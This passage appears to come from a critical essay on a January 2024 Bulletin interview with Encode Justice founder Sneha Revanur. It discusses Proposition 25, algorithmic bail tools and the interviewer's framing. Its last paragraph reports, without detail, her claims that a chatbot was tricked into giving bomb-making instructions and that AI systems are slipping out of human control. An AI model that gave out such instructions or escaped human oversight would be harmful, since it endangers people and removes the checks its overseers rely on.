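The clearest example is from the January 2024 issue, for which the Bulletin looked for people trying to reduce the dangers behind the Doomsday Clock. In *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"*, Drollette spoke to a college sophomore who had founded Encode Justice, a youth organization concerned with AI, at 15. The interview began on page 3, according to its catalog record. Salisbury CND's copy of the newsletter shows that the Bulletin made the whole issue free before that month's Clock announcement.

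Revanur's organization grew out of a campaign against Proposition 25, a 2020 California ballot measure to replace cash bail with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. She had read an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into a similar algorithm, which was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants. Voters rejected the measure by about 13 percentage points.

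The opening text makes stronger claims than Revanur does. It says the measure would have put "biased AI-generated algorithms" into the justice system, whereas she says only that the tools were very similar to the one ProPublica had studied. It also presents the result as a sign of how much one person can accomplish. Drollette doesn't ask who else campaigned against the measure, although a group that began with 20 or 30 students is unlikely to have decided a statewide vote alone.

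Most of his 12 questions are about Revanur's life and her organization. He doesn't seem to have known the policy side well. When he asks about the group's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, she has to explain that it was a White House project, already published in 2022, that she had advised on.

He tells her that popular coverage of computing tended to be "fawning" about ten years earlier, and he thinks he has noticed a change since. He later suggests that technology can be a force for good if people steer it, especially those it affects. But he offers this as a possible summary of what she has been saying, so it's hard to know how strongly he believes it himself.

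Revanur makes all the warnings about catastrophe. She tells Drollette that people have already tricked a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions, and that AI systems are slipping out of human control and could threaten humanity's existence. Drollette next asks whether she expected Encode Justice to be so successful. He doesn't ask what evidence she has for the loss of control or how it might happen.
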